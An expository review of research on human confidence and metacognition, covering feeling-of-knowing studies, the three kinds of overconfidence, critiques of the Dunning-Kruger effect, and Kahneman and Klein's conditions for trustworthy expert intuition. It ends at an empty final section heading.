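The ratings rose with the number of letters the students reported, whether or not the letters were correct. Koriat compared trials that had the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the students gave higher ratings when they had reported more wrong letters. But in 15 of the 19 comparisons where recognition rates differed, they recognised the string less often on the trials with more wrong letters. On two trials, a student reported all four letters of the previous string instead of the current one, and the ratings on those trials averaged 90.

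The ratings were still accurate overall, with an average gamma of 0.55 between a student's ratings and what that student recognised. Koriat attributes this to the fact that 89% of the letters the students reported were correct, so the number of letters was a good guide to what they knew, although they could not tell the right letters from the wrong ones. Caution may have contributed to the high share of correct letters, since the scoring rule gave students a reason to leave out doubtful ones.

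Koriat (1995) studied the feeling of knowing with general-knowledge questions, which are closer than random consonants to what people usually try to remember. Some questions bring an answer to mind for many people and others for few. Those answers may be mostly right or mostly wrong, as when a question about Australia's capital makes people think of Sydney. The feeling of knowing was stronger for questions that brought more answers to mind, whether or not people later recognised the correct one. When most of those answers were right, a stronger feeling predicted better recognition. When most were wrong, it either did not predict recognition or went with worse recognition. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the feeling comes from detecting the correct answer in memory.

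The same pattern appears when people have no memory to search. In an earlier study, Koriat asked American students to match pairs of opposites in Thai, Kannada and Yoruba with their English translations. The students knew none of these languages but chose correctly 58% of the time, perhaps because some sounds suggest certain meanings. They were right on 54% of the matches they called totally wild guesses and on 66% of those they were most confident about. He then ran a version with many pairs where people tended to prefer the wrong translation. On those pairs, more confident matches were less likely to be right. The students seem to have based their confidence on how strongly a match appealed to them, which was a good guide only when the appealing match was usually correct.

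Familiarity and partial information can both contribute to the same judgment. Koriat accepts that the familiarity of a question may matter more at first, before a search has produced much. Later experiments found that both cues strengthen the feeling of knowing, and that partial information matters mostly when the question is familiar. This may be because people search harder when a question looks promising. They do spend longer searching for answers they feel they know, so the feeling affects what they do as well as what they predict.

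### Deciding whether to answer

People taking an exam or testifying in court must decide whether an answer that comes to mind is good enough to give. Goldsmith and Koriat, in *Dolphins on the witness stand?*, report that people who are allowed to withhold answers are much more accurate on those they give than people who must answer every question. People also withhold more answers and become even more accurate when they have a stronger incentive to be accurate.

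Suppose a witness has an answer to each of 20 questions. She feels sure of ten, and these are right 90% of the time. The other ten are right 60% of the time. If she has to answer everything, 15 of her answers will be right on average, or 75%. If she gives only the answers she feels sure of, 90% will be right, but the court will miss six true answers. The better policy depends on how much harm errors do. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, she should give any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right, which means all 20. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 75%, and she should withhold the ten she is unsure of.

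Goldsmith and Koriat identify four things that affect how well a witness does: how much she remembers, how well she can tell her right answers from her wrong ones, how confident she must be before she will answer, and how closely she follows her confidence when deciding whether to answer. To measure these separately, they ask people each question twice. One time, people must answer and rate their confidence in the answer, and the other time they may decline to answer. Students followed their confidence almost perfectly, but research with elderly people and with patients suggests that not everyone does.

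These distinctions help to explain why people sometimes answer too freely. The Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?* describes a study by Pansky and Goldsmith in which a memory test began with either hard or easy questions. People who started with hard questions were more confident about later questions of medium difficulty and volunteered more answers to them, although their threshold for answering was no lower. The early questions seem to have set their expectations of how easily an answer should come to mind, so the medium questions felt easy by comparison.

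Goldsmith and Koriat make a related criticism of the animal experiments, in which the decision to skip also depends on a threshold. They suggest using hesitation as a separate sign of confidence. Researchers could then change the rewards and check whether the animal skips more often while its hesitation stays the same.

People have particular trouble keeping track of their own routine actions. In a survey that Koriat describes, people who went back to check whether they had locked the door reported finding it locked 99% of the time. The checks may still be worthwhile, like those of the apes that looked into a tube when they already knew where the food was.

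### Aiming with an unsteady hand

A robot that has to decide whether to grasp a wine glass needs to know how accurately it can move. People who aim repeatedly at the same point also touch slightly different places. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013) describes an experiment in which Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy tested whether people allow for this scatter. Participants quickly touched a screen that showed a green circle partly overlapping a red one. A touch in the green circle earned 100 points, and a touch in the red circle lost 100 or 500, depending on the condition. A touch in the overlap did both.

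Suppose a person's touches scatter around her aim point equally in every direction, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 4 mm. The circles have a radius of about 9 mm, and the edge of the red one passes through the centre of the green one. If she aims at the green centre, she will hit green about 91% of the time but also hit red about 41% of the time. With a penalty of 500, she will lose about 110 points per touch on average. If she aims about 6 mm farther from the red circle, she will hit green two-thirds of the time and red only about 5% of the time, and gain a little over 40 points per touch on average. A person with a steadier hand could aim closer to the green centre.

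Participants moved their aim as the penalties and positions changed. They earned between 92.0% and 106.9% of the expected winnings from the aim point that was best for their own scatter. (Luck can take a score above 100%.) A natural conclusion is that people know how accurate their movements are.

Zhang and colleagues challenged this conclusion by simulating a person who believes that her touches fall evenly within a fixed circle, when in fact they cluster around the aim point. Her aim would be off by less than 1 mm on average, and she would still earn 97% of the maximum. Good earnings in the pointing task therefore do not show that a person has an accurate model of her own scatter.

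### Choosing the easier target

They therefore designed a task in which a mistaken model would lead to different choices. In the first of two experiments, 18 people practised touching a circular target within a time limit, which let the researchers measure each person's scatter. Everyone's touches varied more vertically than horizontally, with a typical ratio of 1.44. The participants then saw pairs of targets, a rectangle and a circle, and chose which would be easier to hit. They did not touch the targets while choosing, but they knew they would later try to hit a few of their chosen targets and earn money for each success. The researchers adjusted the size of the circle until the person judged the two targets equally easy to hit.

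Suppose a person's touches have a standard deviation of 3 mm horizontally and 4.3 mm vertically. She will hit an upright rectangle, 6 mm wide and 12 mm tall, about 57% of the time, and the same rectangle on its side about 49% of the time. If she knows the shape of her scatter, she should therefore accept a smaller circle in place of the sideways rectangle than in place of the upright one. If she thinks her scatter is equally wide in all directions, she should treat the two rectangles as equivalent.

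Ten of the 18 people chose targets as if their touches had a bell-shaped scatter, and most of them had its overall size about right. But eight of these ten treated the scatter as equally wide in all directions. The remaining eight of the 18 preferred whichever target had the larger area. This would make sense only if their touches were so widely scattered that they were about equally likely to land anywhere near the targets. A person whose touches cluster around the centre should prefer a compact circle to a long, thin rectangle of the same area.

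Both targets carried the same reward, so people only had to judge which one they were more likely to hit. In tasks where both chances and rewards differ, choices can also depend on how people distort probabilities. Wu, Delgado and Maloney had found that people underestimate small chances of success in their own movements and overestimate large ones, the reverse of what they do with ordinary lotteries. Zhang and colleagues' result would hold despite this distortion, because it would not change which target seemed easier.

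The difference between the groups may come partly from how people compare shapes, so the result does not show that half of people know the size of their scatter. When the researchers asked the same participants which target was *larger*, the groups again gave different answers, and those who had seemed to allow for their scatter still matched the rectangles with circles that were too small. People may also know their scatter better when they move than when they choose between pictures. Either way, extensive practice had not given them a model they could use to predict accurately which targets they would hit.

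### Did the movement go as planned?

After reaching for something they can't see, people can judge their success from how the movement felt. *Sensorimotor confidence during explicit motor adaptation* and *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence* measured how precise this feeling is. Participants reached rapidly towards a fixed target, then indicated which direction they thought their hand had gone. In the first study, with 16 people, the direction of the reaches had an average standard deviation of about 3.0 degrees, while participants' sense of where their hand had ended up was less precise, at 5.2 degrees. In the second study, with 20 people, the figures were 4.0 and 7.2 degrees. People also differed more in the precision of this sense than in the accuracy of their reaches.

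A person with the averages from the first study should therefore rely mostly on her aim. If she knows where she aimed and how much her reaches usually vary, she can estimate her hand's direction with a standard deviation of 3.0 degrees before she feels the movement. The most accurate way to combine this estimate with the feeling of the movement is to give the feeling a quarter of the weight, which lowers the standard deviation to about 2.6 degrees.

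Fassold, Locke and Landy (2023) tested how people use these two sources of information. After each reach with an unseen hand, participants set the size of a circle around the target. They earned points if the circle enclosed the place where their hand had ended up, and a smaller circle earned more. Some participants made about the best possible use of both their usual accuracy and how the reach had felt. Others used only their usual accuracy, although they could use the feeling when asked to point out where their hand had gone. Ignoring the feeling does little harm when it is this imprecise, but people who ignore it will hardly change their confidence after an unusually bad reach.

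## Are people with little skill overconfident, and why?

Confidence was a good guide for Koriat's students because most of the letters that came to mind were right. For a person with little skill, most of the answers that come to mind may be wrong, and if they come as easily as right ones would, she will be confident and mistaken. The evidence on this common view is hard to interpret, partly because researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for several different things.

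### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. *Overestimation* is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student who got three questions out of ten right believes he got five. *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking that one did better than other people, as when a student believes she came top but half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers often test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it. These ranges contain the right number less than half the time.

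A person can show one of the three kinds of overconfidence without the others. For example, a runner who is certain she will finish a marathon between 4 hours 30 minutes and 4 hours 35 minutes, and then finishes in 4 hours 10 minutes, has underestimated herself and been overprecise.

Many calibration studies can't separate overestimation from overprecision. In the 1970s, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then had them rate the probability that their answer was right, from 50% to 100%. Confidence was systematically higher than accuracy. But someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur is both overestimating her performance on that question and overrating the precision of her knowledge.

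### Hard quizzes and easy quizzes

How overconfident people look also depends on how hard the questions are. People tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy cite many studies in which people underestimated themselves when a task was easy or they were good at it, including a 1977 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

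Their own experiment measured all three kinds of overconfidence at once. Each of 82 students took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, before learning the results, the students estimated their own score and that of another participant picked at random. The table gives the averages. Overplacement is how far ahead of the other person the students thought they were, minus how far ahead they really were.

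| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, the students overestimated their scores but underestimated how well they had done compared with other people. On the easy quizzes, both errors reversed. But overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. The students' 90% ranges contained the true score 73% of the time overall, and 55% of the time when they had to predict a score before seeing the quiz.

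Moore and Healy explain the first two errors without assuming that people flatter themselves. A student expects a certain score before the quiz and comes out with an impression of how it went. She knows that the impression is unreliable, so she settles on a figure somewhere between the two:

estimate = *w* × expected score + (1 − *w*) × impression

The weight *w* is larger when the impression is a poorer guide. Suppose she expects 5 out of 10, but the quiz is very hard and her impression is that she got 1. If *w* is 0.2 for her own score, she will estimate 1.8. Her impression is a poorer guide to the scores of other people, who may have been luckier or known more, so *w* might be 0.5 for them, and she will guess that they got 3. If everyone really got 1, she has overestimated her own score and still placed herself below average. If the quiz were very easy and her impression were 9, the same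 weights would give 8.2 for herself and 7 for others. The real students' errors were smaller on easy quizzes than on hard ones, perhaps because people can usually tell when they have answered an easy question correctly.

Researchers who pick difficult questions will find that people overestimate their performance. Several studies have found less overestimation when researchers drew questions at random from a familiar subject, which gives a mix of easy and hard ones. Any quiz is, in effect, hard for a person with little skill, so we should expect her to overestimate somewhat even if she judges the evidence as sensibly as anyone else.

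### Kruger and Dunning's four studies

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, proposed that people with little skill judge their own performance less well than others do, because the skills needed to do something well are often the same skills needed to recognise whether one has done it well. A person who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it, and will see nothing wrong with the sentence when she rereads it. Kruger and Dunning call this a dual burden.

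Kruger and Dunning tested students at Cornell University in four studies. In the first, students rated how funny thirty jokes were, and their ratings were compared with those of professional comedians. The other three used questions from a preparation guide for law school admission, questions from a grammar test for teachers, and logic puzzles with cards. Students then estimated their percentile, the percentage of fellow students they thought they would beat. In the last three studies, they also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. The table shows results for the quarter of students who scored lowest.

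| Test | Students in study | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile for ability | Estimated percentile for test | Estimated and actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | not asked | not asked |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 68 | 62 | 14.2 and 9.6 of 20 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 | 61 | 12.9 and 9.2 of 20 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 55 | 53 | 5.5 and 0.3 of 10 |

The top quarter tended to rank themselves too low. In the grammar study, they scored at the 89th percentile but put themselves at the 70th. Kruger and Dunning thought these students had misjudged other people, assuming that their classmates had found the test as manageable as they had.

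To check this, they brought back the top and bottom quarters of the grammar study a few weeks later and had them mark five other students' tests. The bottom quarter marked less accurately, with an average correlation of 0.37 between their marks and the true scores, against 0.66 for the top quarter. After seeing the other tests, the top quarter raised their estimates of their rank, but the bottom quarter did not lower theirs.

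The card puzzles allowed a more direct test. Each showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". Students had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break it. Turning over the 7 is a tempting mistake, since the rule allows anything behind an odd number. Half of the students then spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained such problems, while the others did something unrelated. Afterward, all the students marked their own answers right or wrong. Among students from the bottom quarter, those who were trained marked an average of 9.3 of their 10 answers accurately, and those who weren't marked 3.5 accurately. The trained students' average estimate of their own score fell from 5.3 to 1.0, while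 the untrained students' rose from 5.8 to 6.3.

Kruger and Dunning expected people with little skill to be overconfident where knowing about a subject is most of what it takes to be good at it, and where people know enough to come up with an answer. They did not claim that this happens with every skill. A weak golfer can see where the ball went, and most people know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs.

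### How to get the same graph without a dual burden

Suppose that everyone in a class has a vague impression of how they ranked on a test. The impressions are off by random amounts, and these errors are as large for strong students as for weak ones. Everyone also starts with the belief that they are probably at about the 70th percentile. Because the impressions are vague, each student gives hers a weight of one-fifth and the starting belief a weight of four-fifths. Within each quarter of the class, the random errors average out:

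| Quarter of the class | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12 | 58 | 46 too high |
| Second | 38 | 64 | 26 too high |
| Third | 62 | 68 | 6 too high |
| Highest | 88 | 74 | 14 too low |

Kruger and Dunning found nearly the same pattern. Their bottom quarter overestimated by about 50 points on average, and the other three quarters together by just over 6, as they do here. In this class the bottom quarter's errors are more than three times as large as the top quarter's, although all the students judge themselves equally well, because the shared optimism adds to the weak students' errors and cancels part of the strong students'. Kruger and Dunning had argued that noise could not explain their results because their bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quarter's, but this class shows that noise and shared optimism together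 can produce a similar ratio.

Krueger and Mueller proposed an explanation of this kind in 2002. It predicts that the pattern will reverse when people are pessimistic. If the class had started from the 30th percentile instead of the 70th, the top quarter would have placed themselves 46 points too low and the bottom quarter only 14 points too high. People do place themselves below others when a task feels hard enough, as they did on Moore and Healy's hard quizzes.

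Luck in the test itself produces a separate artefact. Suppose every student has an even chance of getting each of 20 questions right and sensibly estimates that she got 10. The unluckiest quarter will get only about 7 and will appear to have overestimated themselves by about 3. On a second test they would average 10, and their apparent overconfidence would vanish. This effect, called regression to the mean, affects any study that uses the same score to pick out the weak students and to measure the errors in their estimates.

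Kruger and Dunning's training experiment is harder to explain in either way, because the students' answers stayed the same while their estimates changed. It is good evidence that the students had overestimated their scores partly because they did not know how to solve the puzzles. Later researchers designed their tests to answer a different question, whether people with little skill generally have worse judgment than this ignorance alone would produce.

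### Tests that try to separate the explanations

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested for two patterns that noise and optimism would not produce. If people with low ability have less insight into their own ability, their self-estimates should be more scattered than those of able people, and the line relating estimates to ability should bend. They gave 929 people a reasoning test and asked them to rate their own intelligence. The line was essentially straight. The correlation between ability and the size of the errors around the line was only −0.05, as Hiller (2023) reports in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*.

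Hiller doubts that this settles the matter. Participants marked one of 25 boxes, and the researchers converted the boxes into IQ scores in equal steps from 40 to 160. Someone who ticked box 20 was given a self-rated IQ of 135, which is higher than that of 99% of people. Hiller thinks that person more likely meant they were at about the 80th percentile, an IQ of about 112. If so, the conversion exaggerated the errors of able people and understated those of less able people, which could have hidden a real difference. However, he is guessing what people meant by their ticks, and he did not reanalyse the data.

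Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, avoided the problem by asking people how many questions they had got right. They repeated the grammar and logical reasoning studies online, with about 3,500 people in each, and compared two models. In both models, a person starts with a belief about her ability, judges whether each of her answers is right, and combines the two to estimate her score. She misjudges an answer with probability ε. One model gives everybody the same ε, while the other lets ε fall as the score rises, as the dual burden implies.

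The second model fitted better in both studies. In grammar, the best single value of ε was 0.40. When ε could vary, it fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. In logic, it fell from 0.50, which is no better than tossing a coin, to 0.35. With samples this large, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Letting ε vary cut the squared error of the predictions by about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic. In grammar, the typical error in predicting a person's estimated score was 3.76 questions out of 20 with the simpler model and 3.74 with the other.

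Even this small difference may come from carelessness rather than a lack of insight. Someone who clicks through an online test at random will score badly and have little idea how they did. The researchers excluded people who failed a check on the instructions or finished in under five minutes, but some careless participants probably remained.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, measured people's insight into their individual answers. The 151 participants, all students or graduates, solved puzzles by choosing which of two pieces completed a grid of shapes. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. On the next 90, participants also rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end they estimated their overall score and rank. Because the skill measure came from separate puzzles, luck could not make weak participants look overconfident in the way described above.

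Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. The correlation between skill and error was −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score. The imaginary class with equal insight would also show a negative correlation, so the confidence ratings matter more. Participants who did worse on the puzzles were less confident on average, and their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well, by about as much as their weaker performance would predict. Metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts for skill, had a correlation of −0.13 with performance. The researchers could not distinguish this from zero, and the dual burden predicts a positive correlation. They concluded that differences in performance, not metacognition, produced almost all of the pattern.

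This study's participants came from universities, so it included few people with very low ability, and efficiency scores are least reliable among the weakest performers. The researchers also removed six unusually high efficiency scores, all from people in the lower range. Kruger and Dunning's supporters can also point to findings outside the laboratory. A reply in The Psychologist, a magazine, lists medical residents, gun owners, chess players and trainee pilots among the groups that show the effect. But finding that the weakest members of a group overrate themselves does not show why they do it.

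### How much of the effect is left?

People with little skill do overestimate themselves, sometimes by a large margin. In Jansen and colleagues' grammar study, people scored 10.2 out of 20 on average but thought they had scored 12.5, and the lowest scorers overestimated by much more. The part of this error that might come from low scorers being worse at judging their own performance is far smaller. It was undetectable in two of the three later studies, and accounting for it in the third improved prediction by 1% to 2%.

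A simpler mechanism may account for much of the rest. The blog Replication Index points out that weak students have many mistakes to overlook, while a student with a perfect score has none. Suppose everyone overlooks 40% of their mistakes and wrongly doubts 10% of their right answers. Someone with 5 right answers out of 20 will think she got 10.5, and someone with 18 will think he got 17. Her error is more than five times as large as his, although they are equally good at checking their answers.

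On this view, teaching someone a skill improves her self-estimate because she makes fewer mistakes that she could overlook and gets better at spotting her old ones. She doesn't necessarily learn much about how well other people do. After training, Kruger and Dunning's students realized that they had solved almost none of the card puzzles, but they still ranked their test at the 32nd percentile, well above its actual rank. They may have assumed that their classmates had made the same mistakes.

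## When can an expert's confidence be trusted?

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out when an expert's intuition deserves trust, and concluded that the expert's feeling of confidence is a poor reason to trust a judgment. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying professionals whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree but agreed on most points, including the one about confidence. Skilled people do make fewer mistakes and so have fewer to overlook, which might make an expert's confidence a better guide than a novice's.

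### Deciding without comparing options

Klein's view grew out of research on firefighters. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters, who averaged 23 years of experience, about a difficult fire each had handled. Each firefighter told the whole story, and the interviewer then went back over it to find the points at which he could have acted differently. The researchers found evidence that the firefighter had compared options at fewer than 12% of the 156 points identified across the interviews. At more than 80%, he had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what usually works.

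Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. An action comes to mind, and the commander imagines carrying it out. If he foresees a problem, he changes the plan, and he turns to another option only if he can't fix the first.

These accounts come from memory, and people often explain their own thinking badly. To guard against this, the researchers first asked commanders whether they had deliberately compared options, and looked for another explanation only when a commander could not describe doing so. The researchers also had to infer many decision points, because the commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing between options. The study aimed to describe how commanders decide, so the percentages do not measure how often they were right.

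Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* retells one case from the study. A crew twice sprayed a fire in the corner of a living room, with no effect. The lieutenant noticed that the room had become hotter and quieter, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why. A minute after they regrouped outside, the floor collapsed. He had probably sensed that this fire was not behaving like others he had fought. But one case can't show how often lieutenants have such doubts when nothing is wrong.

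Kahneman and Klein describe a similar skill among nurses in neonatal intensive care, drawing on a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter. The nurses could detect a dangerous infection in babies before blood tests confirmed it, but at first they couldn't say how. The researchers asked them about particular babies and drew up a list of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in medical or nursing publications. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings.

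In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, Miletello (1995) explains that no single early sign is enough to identify necrotizing enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease of newborns, because each is likely to appear at some time in any baby on the ward. Experienced nurses so follow the signs over time and look for clusters.

### Clinicians against formulas

Kahneman's doubts about experts began with a book he read in 1955. In it, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success at college and violent behaviour. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the professionals had.

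Later research also found an advantage for formulas over professionals, but a smaller one. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and others of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and professionals in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

One reason is that people are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out the formula that best imitated their judgments. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

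A formula that imitates a clinician can be more accurate than she is, because she judges similar patients differently on different days. Suppose the formula has a correlation of 0.50 with the patients' true diagnoses, and her own judgments have a correlation of 0.80 with the formula. If she departs from the formula at random, her judgments will have a correlation of only 0.80 × 0.50, or 0.40, with the true diagnoses. If she departs from it because she has noticed something it left out, she could do better than 0.50. Goldberg's results suggest that such observations seldom made up for clinicians' inconsistency.

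### Regular cues and the chance to learn them

To explain both records, Kahneman and Klein start from a definition by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who held that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A nurse recognises an infection much as a child recognises a dog. If so, an expert's intuition can be skilled only under two conditions:

- **The environment contains regular cues.** Something that the expert can observe must be reliably connected with what will happen.
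- **The expert has had an adequate chance to learn them.** This takes long practice, with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

A building about to collapse probably gives some sign of it. A share price about to rise probably gives no public sign, because investors would already have acted on it and raised the price. Even regular cues can leave the outcome uncertain. A good poker player still loses many hands, but the better bets win more often over time.

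Their example of an environment without usable cues is political forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's long study, experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. In a burning skyscraper with unexpected structural damage, by contrast, there may be signs of collapse, but a firefighter has had no chance to learn them.

On this view, the studies comparing experts with formulas mostly covered settings where cues were weak. A formula can find weak cues in a large set of records and then use them consistently. It is still often wrong, though less often than a person. Kahneman and Klein point out that these studies did not show clinicians missing a strong, obvious cue that the formula used. Formulas also do better than people when cues are extremely reliable, because people's attention lapses.

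This argument risks circular reasoning. Kahneman and Klein treat the failure of Tetlock's experts as a sign that no one can predict such events. If we call an environment regular whenever its experts do well, and irregular whenever they do badly, no evidence could count against the theory. An independent check is whether a formula can predict the outcome from the information available. This check raises a difficulty for Kahneman and Klein, who count medicine as a fairly regular environment, because formulas had a large advantage over experts in diagnosing throat infections and bowel disorders. They could reply that the cues for these illnesses are weak, or that doctors seldom hear what happened to the patients they sent home. Either reply would need evidence about those particular tasks.

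The two traditions also measure expertise differently. Klein's colleagues usually count someone as an expert if other professionals do, while Kahneman's colleagues compare the person's performance with that of the best available formula. An experienced clinician who does better than a novice but worse than the formula can therefore count as an expert only by the first standard.

### Why a confident feeling proves little

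Skilled and mistaken intuitions both come to mind as a single answer that seems right. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. A quick check would show that it costs 5, but about half of the students at universities such as Harvard and Princeton got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. Kahneman and Klein argue that people cannot tell just from how right an answer feels whether it came from experience or from a mental shortcut.

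They also argue that confidence depends largely on whether the evidence forms a consistent story, even if that evidence is poor. Suppose half of all job applicants would do well. A recruiter notices that an applicant speaks firmly, sits upright and looks him in the eye, and each of these signs gives the right verdict 70% of the time. If the signs were independent, three favourable ones would raise the applicant's chance of doing well to 93%. But if all three appear simply because the applicant is relaxed that day, the second and third add nothing, and the chance is still 70%. A recruiter who overlooks this will be very confident but wrong three times in ten. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a similar error in people generally, who are typically right about 70% of the time when they are 90% confident.

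Koriat's students made a related mistake when recalling wrong letters strengthened their feeling that they knew a string. Kahneman made it in the army, where he assessed candidates for officer training with field tests and interviews. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how the candidate would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate. He named this the *illusion of validity*.

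Kahneman and Klein reconcile this pessimism with the lieutenant's doubt, which was well founded although he could not explain it either. They argue that experts can be good at noticing when a situation departs from a familiar pattern, but that people are not good at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. An expert's alarm at an odd fire is therefore better evidence than an expert's confidence about an ordinary-looking one. They repeat the saying that true experts know when they don't know, but add that non-experts don't know when they don't know, so a client cannot tell which of two confident people is the expert from their confidence alone.

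### Experts who step outside their skill

Kahneman and Klein think professionals are usually skilled at only some parts of their job, which they call *fractionated expertise*. They give the example of a financial analyst who can judge whether a firm will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced, which also depends on what other investors already know. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. *An introduction to the second edition of the Cambridge handbook of expertise* cites a finding that expert auditors disagreed more in their assessments than less experienced auditors did, which is hard to explain if experience improves every part of the job.

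In a study that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1971, experts did not notice the limits of their expertise, though Kahneman and Klein do not present it as an example of this. The participants were trained in statistics, and two had written textbooks on it. When asked how many people various experiments would need, they followed their intuitions and reached wrong conclusions, even though they knew the rules that would have given better answers. They were experts at calculating a sample size but not at guessing one, and nothing in the question made them notice that they were guessing.

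Klein and Kahneman had different boundaries of expertise in mind. Klein thought of people who do their usual task in an unfamiliar situation, such as a doctor whose patient fits no known category. She can take the oddness of the case as a warning. Kahneman thought of people who use familiar knowledge for a new purpose, such as an intelligence analyst who has had plenty of feedback on short-term forecasts and now makes a long-term one. Nothing looks odd to the analyst, because the country and its politicians are still familiar. Similarly, Reder and Ritter's participants thought they could recall the answer to a new calculation because its numbers were familiar.

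Even a change in how information is presented can affect an expert's accuracy. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of everything visible in the photographs, or from both. Trainees did better when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even though it was accurate, probably because it interfered with their usual way of looking.

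### Honest and misleading feedback

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had studied fields such as physics, where the material does not change. According to Kahneman and Klein, his review found real expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots, astronomers and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists.

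The occupations below differ in the feedback that people usually get:

| Work | Usual feedback | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | A clear result after every game | Masters quickly see strong moves |
| Spotting infection in newborns | Tests and symptoms soon settle the matter | Some nurses detect it before the tests do |
| Auditing | Clear for unpaid bills, rare for undetected fraud | Good on some tasks and poor on others |
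| Selecting staff | Only on the people hired | Poor |
| Long-term political forecasting | Years late and open to dispute | No better than newspaper readers |

The pattern fits the two conditions, but these occupations also differ in other ways. Grain does not change while an inspector examines it, whereas a job applicant's behavior can, so we cannot tell from Shanteau's lists alone how much of the difference in performance comes from feedback. Fires also change constantly, but Kahneman and Klein still trust experienced commanders. However, the evidence for the commanders' skill comes largely from their reputation among colleagues.

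Plentiful feedback can also mislead. Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and *wicked* if it is poor, missing or misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for recognising typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues with his fingers, and his predictions were always right because his hands were spreading the disease. Each success would have given him more reason for confidence, and more practice would have infected more patients.

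The same paper defines a wicked environment as a systematic mismatch between the conditions in which people learn something and those in which they use it. Engineers face a similar mismatch when a machine operates in conditions outside its training. One of the paper's examples is a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores. If 80% of the people she hires do well, but 80% of those she rejected would have done well too, the test is useless, and she can't tell because she never sees the rejected applicants work. If she gives her recruits excellent mentors, even more of them will succeed, and she may credit the test. Her confidence would also mislead her if the local university lowered its standards without her knowledge, since her experience would then come from a different group of applicants.

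Hogarth and colleagues report a more direct test of whether honest feedback helps, in which Hogarth and Soyer had people watch a simulation produce outcomes one after another for probability problems that people usually get wrong. The participants then made quite accurate judgments and were confident in them, because the experimenters had designed the environment to be kind. However, the participants were learning about simulated chances and had no professional habits to unlearn.

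### Checking experts on questions with known answers

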